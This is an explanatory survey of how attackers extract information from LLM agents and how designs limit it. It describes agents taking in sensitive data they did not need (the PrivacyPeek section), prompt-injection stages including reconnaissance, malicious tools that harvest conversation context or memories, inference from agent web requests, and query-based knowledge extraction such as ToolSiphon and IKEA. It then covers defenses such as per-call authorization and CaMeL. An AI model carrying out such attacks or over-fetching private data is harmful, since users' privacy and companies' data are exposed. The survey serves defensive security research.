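Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of seeing a difference where there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. With 30% and 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.04 ≈ 59

The attacker needs about 59 trials per condition, or 118 requests, to settle one yes-or-no question about one tool. If the refusal rates were 20% and 10%, the attacker would need nearly 200 trials per condition. If the assistant always refused in one condition and never in the other, four trials per condition would be enough. Each trial should start in a new conversation, because an earlier refusal can affect a later one.

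Testing many possibilities also produces more false positives. At a 5% significance level, an attacker who tries the names of 20 tools that don't exist should expect about one of them to look real.

Randomness therefore makes probing slower and more expensive, but it gives little protection if the attacker can get the data itself. If an assistant refuses to show a stranger's address nine times and shows it on the tenth, the attacker has the address without any statistical analysis of the responses.

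### When the injected text does the looking

An attacker can also gather information from inside the application, by planting text that gets the model to examine its own surroundings. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text enters the model's input.
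2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to ignore its safety training or instructions.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model find out what is within reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives into later sessions, for example in the agent's memory.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
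7. Action on objective: the attacker gets the data, money or control they wanted.

In the second stage, "privilege" means what the model is willing to do, not what its account can access.

Reconnaissance comes before the break-in in a conventional attack, but here it is the third stage, and the injected text carries it out while the model is running. The text can instruct the model to use the tool descriptions and recent messages it already has to identify which files it can open, which other agents it can call, and which actions it can take. This is most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which application will read the text. For example, text on a public web page might reach a shopping assistant or a programming agent with command-line access.

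Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They marked reconnaissance in only one, an August 2024 demonstration known as APwT, in which a prompt explored an AI-powered application to decide its next steps. By comparison, 11 of the 36 showed lateral movement. (The paper is inconsistent about how many attacks had at least four stages. The abstract gives at least 21, the introduction at least 15, and the breakdown by period adds up to 22.)

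*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls reconnaissance optional because an attacker who has chosen a specific product can plan the later steps in advance. It describes two well-known demonstrations that worked this way, with no reconnaissance by the injected text. In one, a calendar invitation got Google's assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user. In the other, an email got an AI email assistant to copy the attack into new messages along with private data.

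One in 36 is a poor estimate of how often attackers do reconnaissance of any kind. Most of the cases are demonstrations against a named product, and anyone who can sign up for that product can study their own copy first. Brodt and colleagues' table would not include that work because it happens before the injection. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) treats reconnaissance as a standard type of payload and notes that attackers may chain goals, first listing the available tools and then reading files, but it does not count how often attackers do this.

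### A tool that receives the agent's context

Many agents let users install tools from public directories, and any of those tools could be malicious. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a tool could obtain the agent's context, meaning the user's request, the conversation so far, or the list of other tools. A tool normally receives only the arguments that the model writes, so the attack works only if the model chooses the tool and puts the context into those arguments.

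Both choices depend on the tool's name and description. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write these by trial and error, using their own copy of an agent and 800 simulated users. They then tested the resulting tools on 200 other simulated users with different requests, histories and tool lists.

The agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the request, 89% when it was the conversation history, and 86% when it was the tool list. When the agent chose it, the text it passed along was almost identical to the user's request. Tool lists were harder to get. On average, 76% of the names the attacker received were correct, and they covered 65% of the real list, for a combined (F1) score of 0.68 out of 1. Across all users, including those for whom the agent never chose the tool, the attacker got about 56% of the tool names.

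An older attack, designed only to get a tool chosen, did so for 69% of users but scored just 0.37 on the tool list. An attack that gets a tool selected doesn't necessarily get the context passed to it.

The malicious tools also worked on models that weren't used in the training. Across six of these models, agents chose the tool-list version for 56% to 85% of users, with the highest rate on GPT-5.1. In a test on a real product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a tool designed to collect conversation history in only 22 of 100 cases. Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, compared with four to six for agents in the main test, which may partly explain the lower rate.

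Four detectors read only the tools' names and descriptions, and missed at least 97% of the malicious ones. The descriptions look like ordinary documentation and contain no obvious command. The tools in this test had harmless code, but a real malicious tool would need code to send the data to the attacker, which other scanners could detect.

Models trained to resist prompt injection did better than Jia and colleagues suggest. When the target was the request, two such versions of Llama-3-8B chose the malicious tool for 8% and 10% of users, down from 43% for the original. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models becoming worse at using tools. The quality of the models' arguments did decline, but the rate at which they chose the correct tool fell only from 18% to 15% and 17%, which seems too little to explain the result. The original model was so poor at choosing tools that the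 result may not carry over to better models.

The attack works only if someone installs the malicious tool, so a customer of the online shop couldn't use it against the support assistant unless the shop's developers had added the tool. In most cases the agent called the malicious tool first and then stopped, before any other tool had returned data. The attacker would then learn what the user wanted and which tools the agent had, but not what data those tools could retrieve.

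### What an agent's web requests reveal

An agent's actions can reveal private information that the agent never sends. Liang, Deng and colleagues showed in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (November 2026) that an attacker can infer what a user asked from the links the user's agent follows.

The attacker in the study controls one website and can place a link to it on a page that the agent reads. The site offers several topics, the agent opens the one that suits its task, and the attacker sees which page it requested. The site then offers narrower topics. In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent chooses biological mechanisms over clinical outcomes, then immune response over disease development. After these two requests, the attacker has a good idea of what the agent is researching.

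An attacker can offer an agent several options at once and infer from its choice which one fits its private context. If k options are equally likely and the agent always chooses the one that fits, each choice reveals log₂ k bits of information, so four options reveal two bits. Four such rounds could distinguish 256 possibilities.

Liang and colleagues compared six signals an attacker could read from an agent's requests. Each trial had four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

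| Signal | Correct inferences when the signal appeared |
|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 93.8% |
| Whether it makes a request | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 73.5% |
| The order of its requests | 67.9% |
| How much data it downloads | 62.4% |
| How long it waits | 58.6% |

Timing was the least reliable signal because network delays vary so much. Even the best signal became less reliable when the attacker wanted more detail. If each of four successive choices were 93.8% reliable, the attacker would get all four right about 77% of the time. The measured rate was 49%, so the finer choices were less reliable. Trying to get the same detail from a single choice succeeded only 14% of the time.

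The full attack, called SNOOP, keeps track of earlier choices and backtracks when the agent stops responding. Liang and colleagues ran it on four agents, each with three models, using 500 StackExchange questions and 378 conversation turns from 26 user personas. SNOOP got a usable series of choices for 94% of the questions and 83% of the conversation turns. In those cases, it recovered the concepts in the user's question with an average F1 of 0.89 for StackExchange and 0.79 for the conversations. It also pieced together facts about the personas, such as their location and interests, with an F1 of 0.80. It needed about six probes per question.

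A language model guessed the user's question from the agent's choices, but it might have been relying on its general knowledge. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's real choices with random ones. For one pairing of agent and model, F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.1, which is strong evidence that the information came from the choices.

The 94% is probably too high for an attack on the open web. The researchers first ran the agents to see which pages they visited early in each task, then put the link on those pages. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the target's agent happens to read.

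Passive observation seems to reveal much less. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models records of agents' tool calls, without the conversations, and had them infer facts about 1,000 invented users. The models succeeded 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% for guessing from general knowledge. The scores aren't directly comparable with SNOOP's, but an attacker who can choose the options has an advantage over one who can only watch.

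Four existing defenses lowered SNOOP's F1 by at most 0.03. They look for injected commands, actions unrelated to the task, or private data leaving the system, and opening a relevant link involves none of these. Liang and colleagues' defense has the agent download every page that a site links to and choose among the copies privately. This lowered F1 to 0.39 for both the StackExchange questions and the personas, mostly by hiding the real choices among false ones, but the agents had to fetch more than four times as many pages.

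## How much stored knowledge can be extracted through ordinary answers?

An attacker who knows which tools an application has can start collecting the data those tools hold. One answer usually draws on only a few stored records, but hundreds of answers can add up to a copy of most of the source. The attacker may need only an ordinary account.

### Three kinds of target

The targets differ in what stands between the attacker's question and the stored text.

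- **Documents in a retrieval system.** The application searches with the user's question, or something close to it, so the attacker has fairly direct control over which passages come back.
- **An agent's memory.** Many agents save past interactions and search them later. A record might hold a user's request and the agent's solution, so a doctor's question about treatment can expose a patient's condition.
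- **Sources behind tools.** These are the files, databases and search indexes that an agent reaches through a tool call. Because the model writes the search terms, the attacker's own wording may never reach the source.

The online shop's policy search belongs to the third group, even though it searches documents, because the model decides when to call it and what to search for.

### Coverage and fidelity

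Coverage is the share of distinct records the attacker recovers. Fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original, in wording or meaning.

Suppose a source has 10 records. One attacker copies two of them word for word, which is 20% coverage with perfect fidelity. Another gets the main facts of eight records, with a 50% match in wording and a 90% match in meaning. The second attacker has done better if the source is a price list, but perhaps not if it is source code.

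Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, combine the two measures into one score. They pair each extracted record with at most one original and give each pair a quality q, the square root of the wording match times the meaning match. With N originals and M extracted records:

score = 2 × (sum of q over all pairs) / (N + M)

The first attacker scores 2 × 2 / (10 + 2) = 0.33. For the second, q is √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67, so the score is 2 × 8 × 0.67 / (10 + 8) = 0.60. If the second attacker's results also included eight invented records, M would rise to 16 and the score would fall to 0.41.

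Some studies instead report efficiency, the share of retrieved passages that are new to the attacker. An attack can be very efficient and still retrieve only a tiny part of a large collection.

### Documents: from copying to ordinary questions

*RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) automated an attack that had mostly depended on handwritten prompts. Its agent gets the model to print the passages it has retrieved, then uses each one to write questions that draw out related text the agent hasn't seen. The agent recovered over 70% of the passages in private collections, including in applications the researchers built from public data on OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze. In simulation, an earlier method recovered 3.22% when the attacker knew nothing about the subject.

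RAG-Thief is conspicuous because it asks for copies of the stored text. A filter can look for such requests, or compare each reply with the stored text and block close matches. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, an attack that evades both checks by asking natural questions about the system's subject and collecting the content of the answers. It avoids topics that produced refusals or irrelevant answers, and topics it has already covered.

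IKEA's headline result is that it extracted over 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate. The 91% probably measures efficiency rather than coverage of the dataset. The study's medical dataset has about 112,000 entries, and the model received four passages per question, so recovering 91% of the entries would have taken more than 25,000 questions.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks under the same conditions and found a much lower efficiency for IKEA, averaging 24.5% across four datasets. The answers IKEA obtained also shared almost no wording with the retrieved text. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, IKEA scored below 2% for copied wording, while an attack that openly asked for copies scored 53% and 99%.

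An attacker can extract useful knowledge even when scores for wording are low. Wang and colleagues built a substitute system from IKEA's extractions that answered questions nearly as well as the original. To check that the answers didn't just come from the model's own knowledge, they also compared extraction with and without retrieval and tried documents too recent for the model to have seen. According to *RAGLeak* (2026), verbatim copying is generally faithful but easy to detect, while paraphrase is harder to detect but may lose or change details.

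A newer attack, RAGCrawler, uses a knowledge graph (a map of things and the relations between them) to choose its next question. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that the attack's best result was 84.4% coverage, in the proper sense of the term, within 1,000 queries.

### Memory: isolation closes one route

In 2025 the MEXTRA attack showed that a user could extract an agent's stored records through conversation alone. Such attacks threaten other people's privacy when several users share one memory store. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 now tie each user's memory to an identifier. An attacker's questions can then retrieve only the attacker's own records.

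Gao and colleagues accept that this stops extraction by other users, but their attack, SPORE, extracts memories through a malicious tool. Agents often put remembered details into tool calls, such as a patient's health conditions in a request for an appointment. The malicious tool's responses make the agent look up more memories and send them in further calls. On agents running GPT-5-mini, SPORE recovered 80.0% of a user's records with no limit on how often the user triggered the tool, and 47.0% after 20 triggers.

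The attacker reads the tool's inputs rather than the agent's replies, so this isn't extraction through ordinary answers. As with the malicious tools in ContextLeak, the attack depends on somebody adding the tool to the agent. Still, a company can't treat per-user memory as safe once its agent uses outside tools.

### Knowledge behind a tool

Zang and colleagues studied the third target in August 2026. Their attacker sends ordinary requests and sees only the final answers, not the system prompt, the tool calls or the raw results. The attacker knows roughly what the target tool does, for instance from the product's description. In one setting the attacker also has rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, without their names or parameters, while in the other the attacker has to guess what other tools the agent has. The attacker does not try to bypass permissions.

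The agent may hinder the attacker by picking the wrong tool, such as sending a question about refund rules to a product FAQ instead of the refund policy. Even when it picks the right tool, it may shorten the question. For example, it may reduce a detailed account of symptoms to a search for "headache", which keeps returning the same records.

The attack, ToolSiphon, addresses the first problem by wording its requests around what the target tool does that similar tools don't. It addresses the second by building each new question around short, specific items from earlier answers, such as names and values. The agent is less likely to drop these items than a long description, and they lead to records the attacker hasn't seen.

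#### The main test

The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools: the target, two related tools and seven unrelated ones. The six sources, two for each of three tool types, held 200 records each. The attacker could ask 200 questions per source.

| Tool type | Sources | Combined score, other tools described | Combined score, other tools unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Medical consultations, financial phrases | 83.5% | 77.0% |
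| Database | Marketing emails, Pokémon | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Search engine | Chinese statutes, a collection for studying gender bias in search | 80.5% | 72.0% |

Zang and colleagues compared ToolSiphon with six alternatives: plain questions, a blunt demand for everything, adapted versions of RAG-Thief, IKEA and MEXTRA, and a version of IKEA given the same information about the tools as ToolSiphon. The last was the strongest of the six, with a combined score of 34.0% compared with ToolSiphon's 76.0% when the attacker had the other tools' descriptions. This version of IKEA found little new after about 50 to 70 questions.

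A further test removed each half of the method in turn. These are averages for the medical, email and law sources, with the other tools described:

| Version | Coverage | Match in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Aiming at the target tool only | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| Following up earlier answers only | 56.7% | 24.0% |
| Both | 71.7% | 83.7% |

Aiming alone produces good copies of a few records. Following up alone reaches many more, but it also gathers text from the wrong tools, which lowers the average match.

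How well these figures apply elsewhere depends on the size of the source. Two hundred questions is a generous allowance for 200 records. With the same allowance, the attack's performance stayed steady up to 500 records, then declined at 700 and 1,000. The same number of questions would extract a far smaller share of a company's million documents, although that share might still include what a competitor wanted.

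The datasets are also public, so the model may have learned some of their content in training. A run without the target tool would show how much of each "recovered" record the model could have supplied by itself. To avoid loose matches, a judge model counted a record as recovered only if the text referred to the same record and kept its core information. Human experts checked 400 of its decisions and found a false-positive rate of 2.4%.

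#### How ordinary use compares

Ordinary questions also extract a good deal of the stored knowledge. Zang and colleagues asked the medical agent 200 expert-level questions from MedQA, and the answers covered 41% of the records, half the 82% that ToolSiphon reached. With 1,000 MedQA questions, coverage was 53%.

The larger difference was in how well the answers reconstructed the source. The MedQA questions had a combined score of 29%, compared with 84% for ToolSiphon. At a thousand questions, the MedQA score fell to 21%. Coverage had risen, but so had the amount of text that matched no record. Ordinary users want answers to particular questions and tend to revisit the same subjects, while the attacker looks for new material.

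#### Commercial platforms

The researchers also built private agents on GPTs, Coze and Dify with the same sources and tools. The system prompt told each agent not to disclose its files or tool results. ToolSiphon worked on all three with 200 questions. It generally recovered more on Coze and Dify, especially from the medical and law sources, and less on GPTs for some datasets.

These tests show that the platforms' standard machinery doesn't stop the attack, but not how well it would work against a company's finished product, which might limit the number of questions per account or watch for unusual use.

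### What knowing the other tools is worth

ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of records on average when it had descriptions of the application's other tools, and 66.3% when it didn't. At those rates, hiding the descriptions would protect about 16 records in a source of 200, and an attacker would still extract about 133.

The gain is small partly because the attacker can guess the descriptions. ToolSiphon has a language model invent descriptions of tools that such an agent might have, and uses these in place of the real ones. When it used the invented descriptions, 97.2% of its questions reached the target tool, compared with 98.0% for the real ones. The other half of the method learns from answers and needs no descriptions. Even without the real descriptions, ToolSiphon recovered far more than the strongest older attack did with them (47.0%).

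The attacker knew roughly what the target tool did in both settings, so the eight points don't measure the value of hiding everything. When the researchers shortened or garbled the target's description in the second setting, coverage on three sources fell from 65.3% to 52.3% in the worst case. The target's own description therefore probably helps an attacker more than all the others combined. It is also the hardest to hide, since customers need to know what an assistant can help with.

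Confusing the attacker about where an answer came from had a much larger effect. The researchers replaced the two related tools with tools that had the same function as the target but held different records. The average combined score fell from 75% to 31% with one such tool and to 13% with two. An attacker who doesn't care which source the content came from could keep all of it, so decoy tools filled with real records would protect very little.

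### Defenses and their cost

The simplest defense Zang and colleagues tested, a filter for words such as "copy" and "repeat", had little effect because ToolSiphon doesn't need those words. Coverage of the medical source fell from 82% to 77%, and coverage of the emails fell from 59% to 58%. Asking GPT-5.1 to judge the intent of each question worked better but didn't stop the attack, because each question looks reasonable by itself. A monitor would have to consider many questions together.

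An instruction in the system prompt to refuse extraction requests gave the largest reduction among the general defenses:

| Source | Coverage, other tools described | With instruction | Coverage, other tools unknown | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 82% | 58% | 74% | 52% |
| Emails | 59% | 42% | 54% | 38% |
| Law | 74% | 63% | 69% | 59% |

The instruction cut coverage by 10 to 24 percentage points, more than hiding the other tools did. The attacker still obtained over half of the medical and law records.

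Adding noise to retrieval reduced extraction from the document tools, but the method doesn't apply to the other two types. Because it alters the retrieved content, it may also worsen answers to legitimate questions, a drawback that Zang and colleagues mention but don't quantify. An output filter that blocks replies too close to the stored text helped most with the medical source, but it misses replies that paraphrase facts or reveal them a few at a time. Such a filter, or an instruction to refuse, could also frustrate a customer who has a good reason to want the exact text of a returns policy.

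Qi and colleagues give better evidence of what users lose when a defense is added. One of their defenses discards any passage whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 brought nearly every attack's efficiency close to zero. But as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the system lost much of its ability to find passages that legitimate questions needed. At 0.3 it kept more of that ability but was less protected against attacks that ask natural questions.

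With a threshold in place, IKEA's average efficiency rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. This is probably because efficiency is the number of new passages divided by all passages retrieved, and the threshold removes some of the useless ones. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the attacker extracted more.

Another defense told the model to summarise only what the question required. On the Vietnamese medical data, this cut one attack's copied wording from 100% to about 4%. Summarising protects the text of a novel well, but is less useful for a database of prices or diagnoses, where a summary can contain everything worth stealing. It would also be a poor choice for a legal assistant whose users need the wording of a clause.

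### Records the user may see, and records the user may not

ToolSiphon recovers only records that the attacker's account could already retrieve a few at a time. The harm comes from collecting many of them. A competitor could rebuild a product from another company's research reports without paying for the research, even though a customer was entitled to each answer. Access to records the user has no right to see is a different failure, usually caused by a missing permission check on the tool.

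The online shop's policy documents are open to every customer, so extracting all of them would do the shop little harm. But its orders are private, and revealing one stranger's address is a breach even if coverage is close to zero.

An access-control test by Zang and colleagues shows that the two problems are separate. They randomly assigned the records in three sources to Normal, Plus and Pro tiers and gave the attacker an account at each level. The server filtered records by the account's level before returning anything, so neither the user's words nor the model's arguments could bypass the filter. The attacker recovered nothing above the account's level in any of the nine combinations of source, account and forbidden tier. In the 18 permitted combinations, average coverage was 68.6%, about the same as with no access control.

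Many tools may have no such limits. The researchers examined the documentation of 4,626 knowledge tools and found that 56.2% described no control finer than access to the whole tool. They also examined the code of 735 official Dify plugins, and 76.2% had no finer control. Some of these tools presumably serve public information, which needs no per-user limits, and a plugin may call a service that makes its own checks. The figures are therefore an upper estimate of how many tools lack a control they need.

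Agents add to the problem by fetching more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 harmless tasks with no attacker involved. One task needed two laboratory results, but the agent could also request the whole patient record, including the national identity number and home address. The share of tasks in which an agent took in sensitive data it didn't need ranged from 6.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks tended to over-fetch more.

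Once such data is in the model's input, a follow-up question may be enough to extract it. When the researchers switched off the tools after each task and asked a follow-up question, the models disclosed a sensitive item in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases. In some of these cases, the test had detected no earlier over-fetching. A privacy instruction in the system prompt reduced over-fetching in all five models that received it, but by less than half in each.

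## Which designs leave less to find?

An instruction to the model can reduce leaks, but the model may not follow it. Removing things from the application, such as an account's excess access or a password in the prompt, is more dependable. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes testing such measures by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes, then asking whether the application still keeps the agent within the authority it received. A rule in the system prompt fails this test because only the model enforces it.

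### Checking each call against the signed-in user

Per-call authorization removes the gap between what a tool can do and what its user is allowed to do. When the model requests a call, the application's code takes the user's identity from the login session and checks whether that user may take that action with those arguments. The code refuses the call if no rule allows it or if the check produces an error.

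The tool still needs an account for the database. Passing on the user's own login is safest, because the database then applies the user's rights even if a programmer has forgotten a check. With a shared service account, every tool needs its own check, and one missing check can let users reach data beyond their own rights. Many databases offer a compromise called row-level security, in which the code passes the current customer's identity to the database, which then hides other customers' rows.

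A single check may miss a harmful call or lack the information to judge it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check in the code that runs the agent can refuse both the salary lookup and the email without identifying the invitation as malicious, because the user granted only permission to read the calendar. But it misses any call that reaches the email service by another route. A check at the email service would intercept that call, but with only a valid login and an outside recipient to go on, it would have to block all outside email or let this one through. The paper therefore recommends checks at several points.

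Users can still collect records they are allowed to see, a few at a time. An attacker can also plant an instruction that takes advantage of the victim's own access rights, for instance to forward the victim's mail to a stranger, unless the rules also restrict recipients.

Permission checks add little delay. Dantuluri and Sundi's check took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, while a model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. A check that queries a separate permissions service would be slower. Writing the rules takes more work. Many companies have never recorded what each user may do through each tool, and a rule that is too strict blocks legitimate work. Companies also have to decide whose rights apply to scheduled tasks, because nobody is signed in when they run.

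### Filtering documents before the search

The application should also filter retrieved documents by the user's permissions before the model sees them. When it indexes a document, it stores a list of who may read it. When a user asks a question, the code takes the user's groups from the session and passes them to the search engine as a filter. The engine ranks only the passages that the user may read, and the model receives the highest-ranked ones. Because restricted passages don't enter the model's input, no prompt can extract them from it.

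Removing forbidden passages before the search ranks results reveals less than removing them afterwards. Suppose an employee searches the company's files for redundancy plans, and the five closest passages include three from a confidential board paper. If the application removes those three after the search, the model gets two. An employee who can see the list of sources, and normally gets five, can infer that three restricted passages match the question. Rewording the question a few times might reveal what they are about. If the filter applies before the ranking, the employee gets the five closest permitted passages and can't tell from the number whether any restricted ones matched.

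In Zang and colleagues' test, filtering by account level cut the extraction of forbidden records to zero, but permitted records remained about as exposed as before.

The filter depends on its lists being accurate and current. If the index updates overnight, an employee who leaves a team can still read the team's documents until the update. The filter also treats a confidential paragraph pasted into a public document as public. An application can undo the filter by saving an answer it gave to one user and reusing it for another. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a security company's summary of the 2025 list, includes this kind of mixing between users among the risks of retrieval.

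Keeping the lists up to date takes engineering work, especially when documents come from several systems that define groups differently. Filtering can also slow down a search or worsen its results when a user may read only a tiny part of a large collection. The assistant also can't answer some harmless questions, such as which department handles a matter, if the only document with the answer is restricted.

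### Offering only the tools a session needs

An application can choose which tools to list for the model in each session, based on facts such as whether the user has signed in, their account type and what they are trying to do. It must also refuse calls to any tool that isn't on the list, because an attacker may know a tool's name from elsewhere and persuade the model to request it.

The developers of AgentDojo tested a design in which a model reads the user's request and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results from their logs for 76 tasks. Filtering the tools this way cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. A classifier that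 looks for injected text reduced attack success almost as much, to 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks.

Those runs used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models resist the same attacks much better. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), AgentDojo's standard injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defense. A tool filter would have almost no successful attacks left to prevent in that test, but it would still shorten the list of tools an attacker could extract.

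This kind of filter protects better against planted text than against the user, who writes the request it filters on. If a customer asks for a refund, the refund tool becomes available. Limits based on the account are harder to get around, because rewording a request doesn't give a customer a manager's permissions. Neither approach controls a tool's arguments, which still need per-call authorization.

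Filtering with a model adds a model call before the work begins. It can also make a task fail if the need for a tool only becomes clear halfway through. The code could add tools later when the agent requests them, but planted text could then trigger the request. The list also needs maintenance. *Authorization Architectures* recommends a new approval whenever somebody adds a tool or a server changes a tool's description, because either can widen what an agent can do without a change to the application's code.

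### Keeping credentials and access rules out of the prompt

The code that runs a tool can add the password or service key after the model has requested the call. The model never receives the credential, so it can't reveal the credential to a user. Developers can put access rules in the code too. The prompt may still explain that refunds over £100 need a manager's approval, so that the model can tell customers, but the refund tool enforces the limit.

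In the 2026 edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications, OWASP replaced "system prompt leakage" with a broader entry, "hidden context exposure". According to SecureFlag, a security training company, the new entry also covers tool schemas and retrieved text, and OWASP recommends that developers assume attackers can discover all of it.

Hiding a password doesn't limit what an attacker can do through the tool that uses it. Someone who can make the model call the refund tool doesn't need the payment company's key. Some valuable text, such as detailed instructions for a specialist task that a competitor might want to copy, also has to stay in the prompt because the model needs it.

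This is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt. The shop needs somewhere safe to store keys and some code to enforce its rules. If it removes a rule from the prompt, the model may attempt calls that the code refuses, which wastes time and confuses customers. If it keeps a copy in the prompt, someone has to update both versions when the rule changes.

### Giving the same answer to every refused lookup

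If a tool looks up order 5521 and then checks who owns it, its response may differ depending on whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist. The tool can avoid this by querying for an order whose number is 5521 *and* whose owner is the signed-in customer. The database then returns no rows in both cases, and the code sends the model the same "not found" result. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the attacker learns nothing from the reply about whether the order exists.

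The model may still phrase two refusals differently, but the difference can't reveal whether the order exists, because nothing in the model's input indicates that. The two lookups should also take about the same time because the same query runs in both cases, although how the database stores its records could leave a small difference.

Every tool has to follow the same rule. If the order lookup returns "not found" but the refund tool returns "amount too high", the attacker will use the refund tool to confirm that the order exists. The refund tool should therefore check ownership before the amount.

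This is less convenient for customers, because someone who mistypes an order number gets the same reply as someone signed in to the wrong account, and neither learns what went wrong. Support staff can look up the real reason if the code records it in a log that customers can't see.

Uniform denials can also conflict with the practice of explaining refusals to users. *Authorization Architectures* recommends showing users enough about a refusal for them to contest it, and some systems name the permission that a refused request lacked. An application can explain refusals and still keep its denials uniform if the explanation doesn't depend on the record. For example, "This app needs permission to read orders" is safe if the reply would be the same for every order number.

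### Narrowing authority as agents delegate

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. If the first agent passes on its own credentials, a compromised helper can do everything the first agent could. Let A₀ be the authority that a user grants to the first agent, A₁ the authority that this agent passes to a second, and so on. Then the rule is:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

The symbol ⊇ means "includes all of". An agent can pass on some or all of its authority, but can't add to it. For example, if the shop's assistant handed a return to another agent, it might let that agent read one order for five minutes.

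Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that enforces this rule. The user's sign-in produces a signed token that lists what the first agent may do. To delegate, that agent exchanges its token at the broker for a narrower one, which expires quickly and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks the token on every tool call and records the chain of delegation. Any change to a token invalidates its signature. Revoking a token also revokes every token that agents obtained with it.

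In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper could take all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential, and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design.

These results mostly confirm that the code does what its design requires. A shared credential reaches everything by definition, and random forgeries should fail against any sound signature. The tests didn't use a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to a real agent framework. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. The broker also can't detect misuse within the granted authority. If an agent has permission to send refunds and an attacker tricks it into sending one, the token is valid. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product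 based on the same principles.

#### How existing systems measure up

*Authorization Architectures* proposes seven requirements for agents that use tools, and Dantuluri and Sundi propose eight. Both lists require that each action can be traced to the person who authorized it, that authority can only narrow and eventually expires, that enforcement happens outside the model, and that logs are reliable. Dantuluri and Sundi also require that stolen credentials be useless to the thief and that keys be replaced automatically. *Authorization Architectures* also limits what an agent may learn by combining many permitted results.

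*Authorization Architectures* rates three set-ups against its list. The first two ratings rely on published documentation, and the third set-up is hypothetical.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agents in two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority only narrows | None | None | None |
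| Limit on combined information | None | None | None |
| Expiry and revocation | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Enforcement on every call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Partial | Substantial | None |

Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for running agents, checks every call, but against the permissions of the agent's role. When one agent calls another, the calling agent doesn't pass on a narrowed version of the permissions the user granted. The "limit on combined information" row matters most for knowledge extraction. ToolSiphon rebuilt whole collections from answers that were each permitted, and the paper found no type of mechanism that fully addressed this.

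Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, so developers have to implement them, much as Mellafe Zuvic found for an overlapping set. MCP fully met one requirement, short-lived tokens, and partly met several others. Its exact score is unclear because two tables in the paper are inconsistent. In one, MCP gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for logs, while the other has the reverse. In both tables, MCP doesn't narrow authority from one agent to the next.

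### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Another group of designs addresses the gap between message roles. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the notes.
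2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results as variables, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it do anything else.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains. Values computed from other values inherit their labels.
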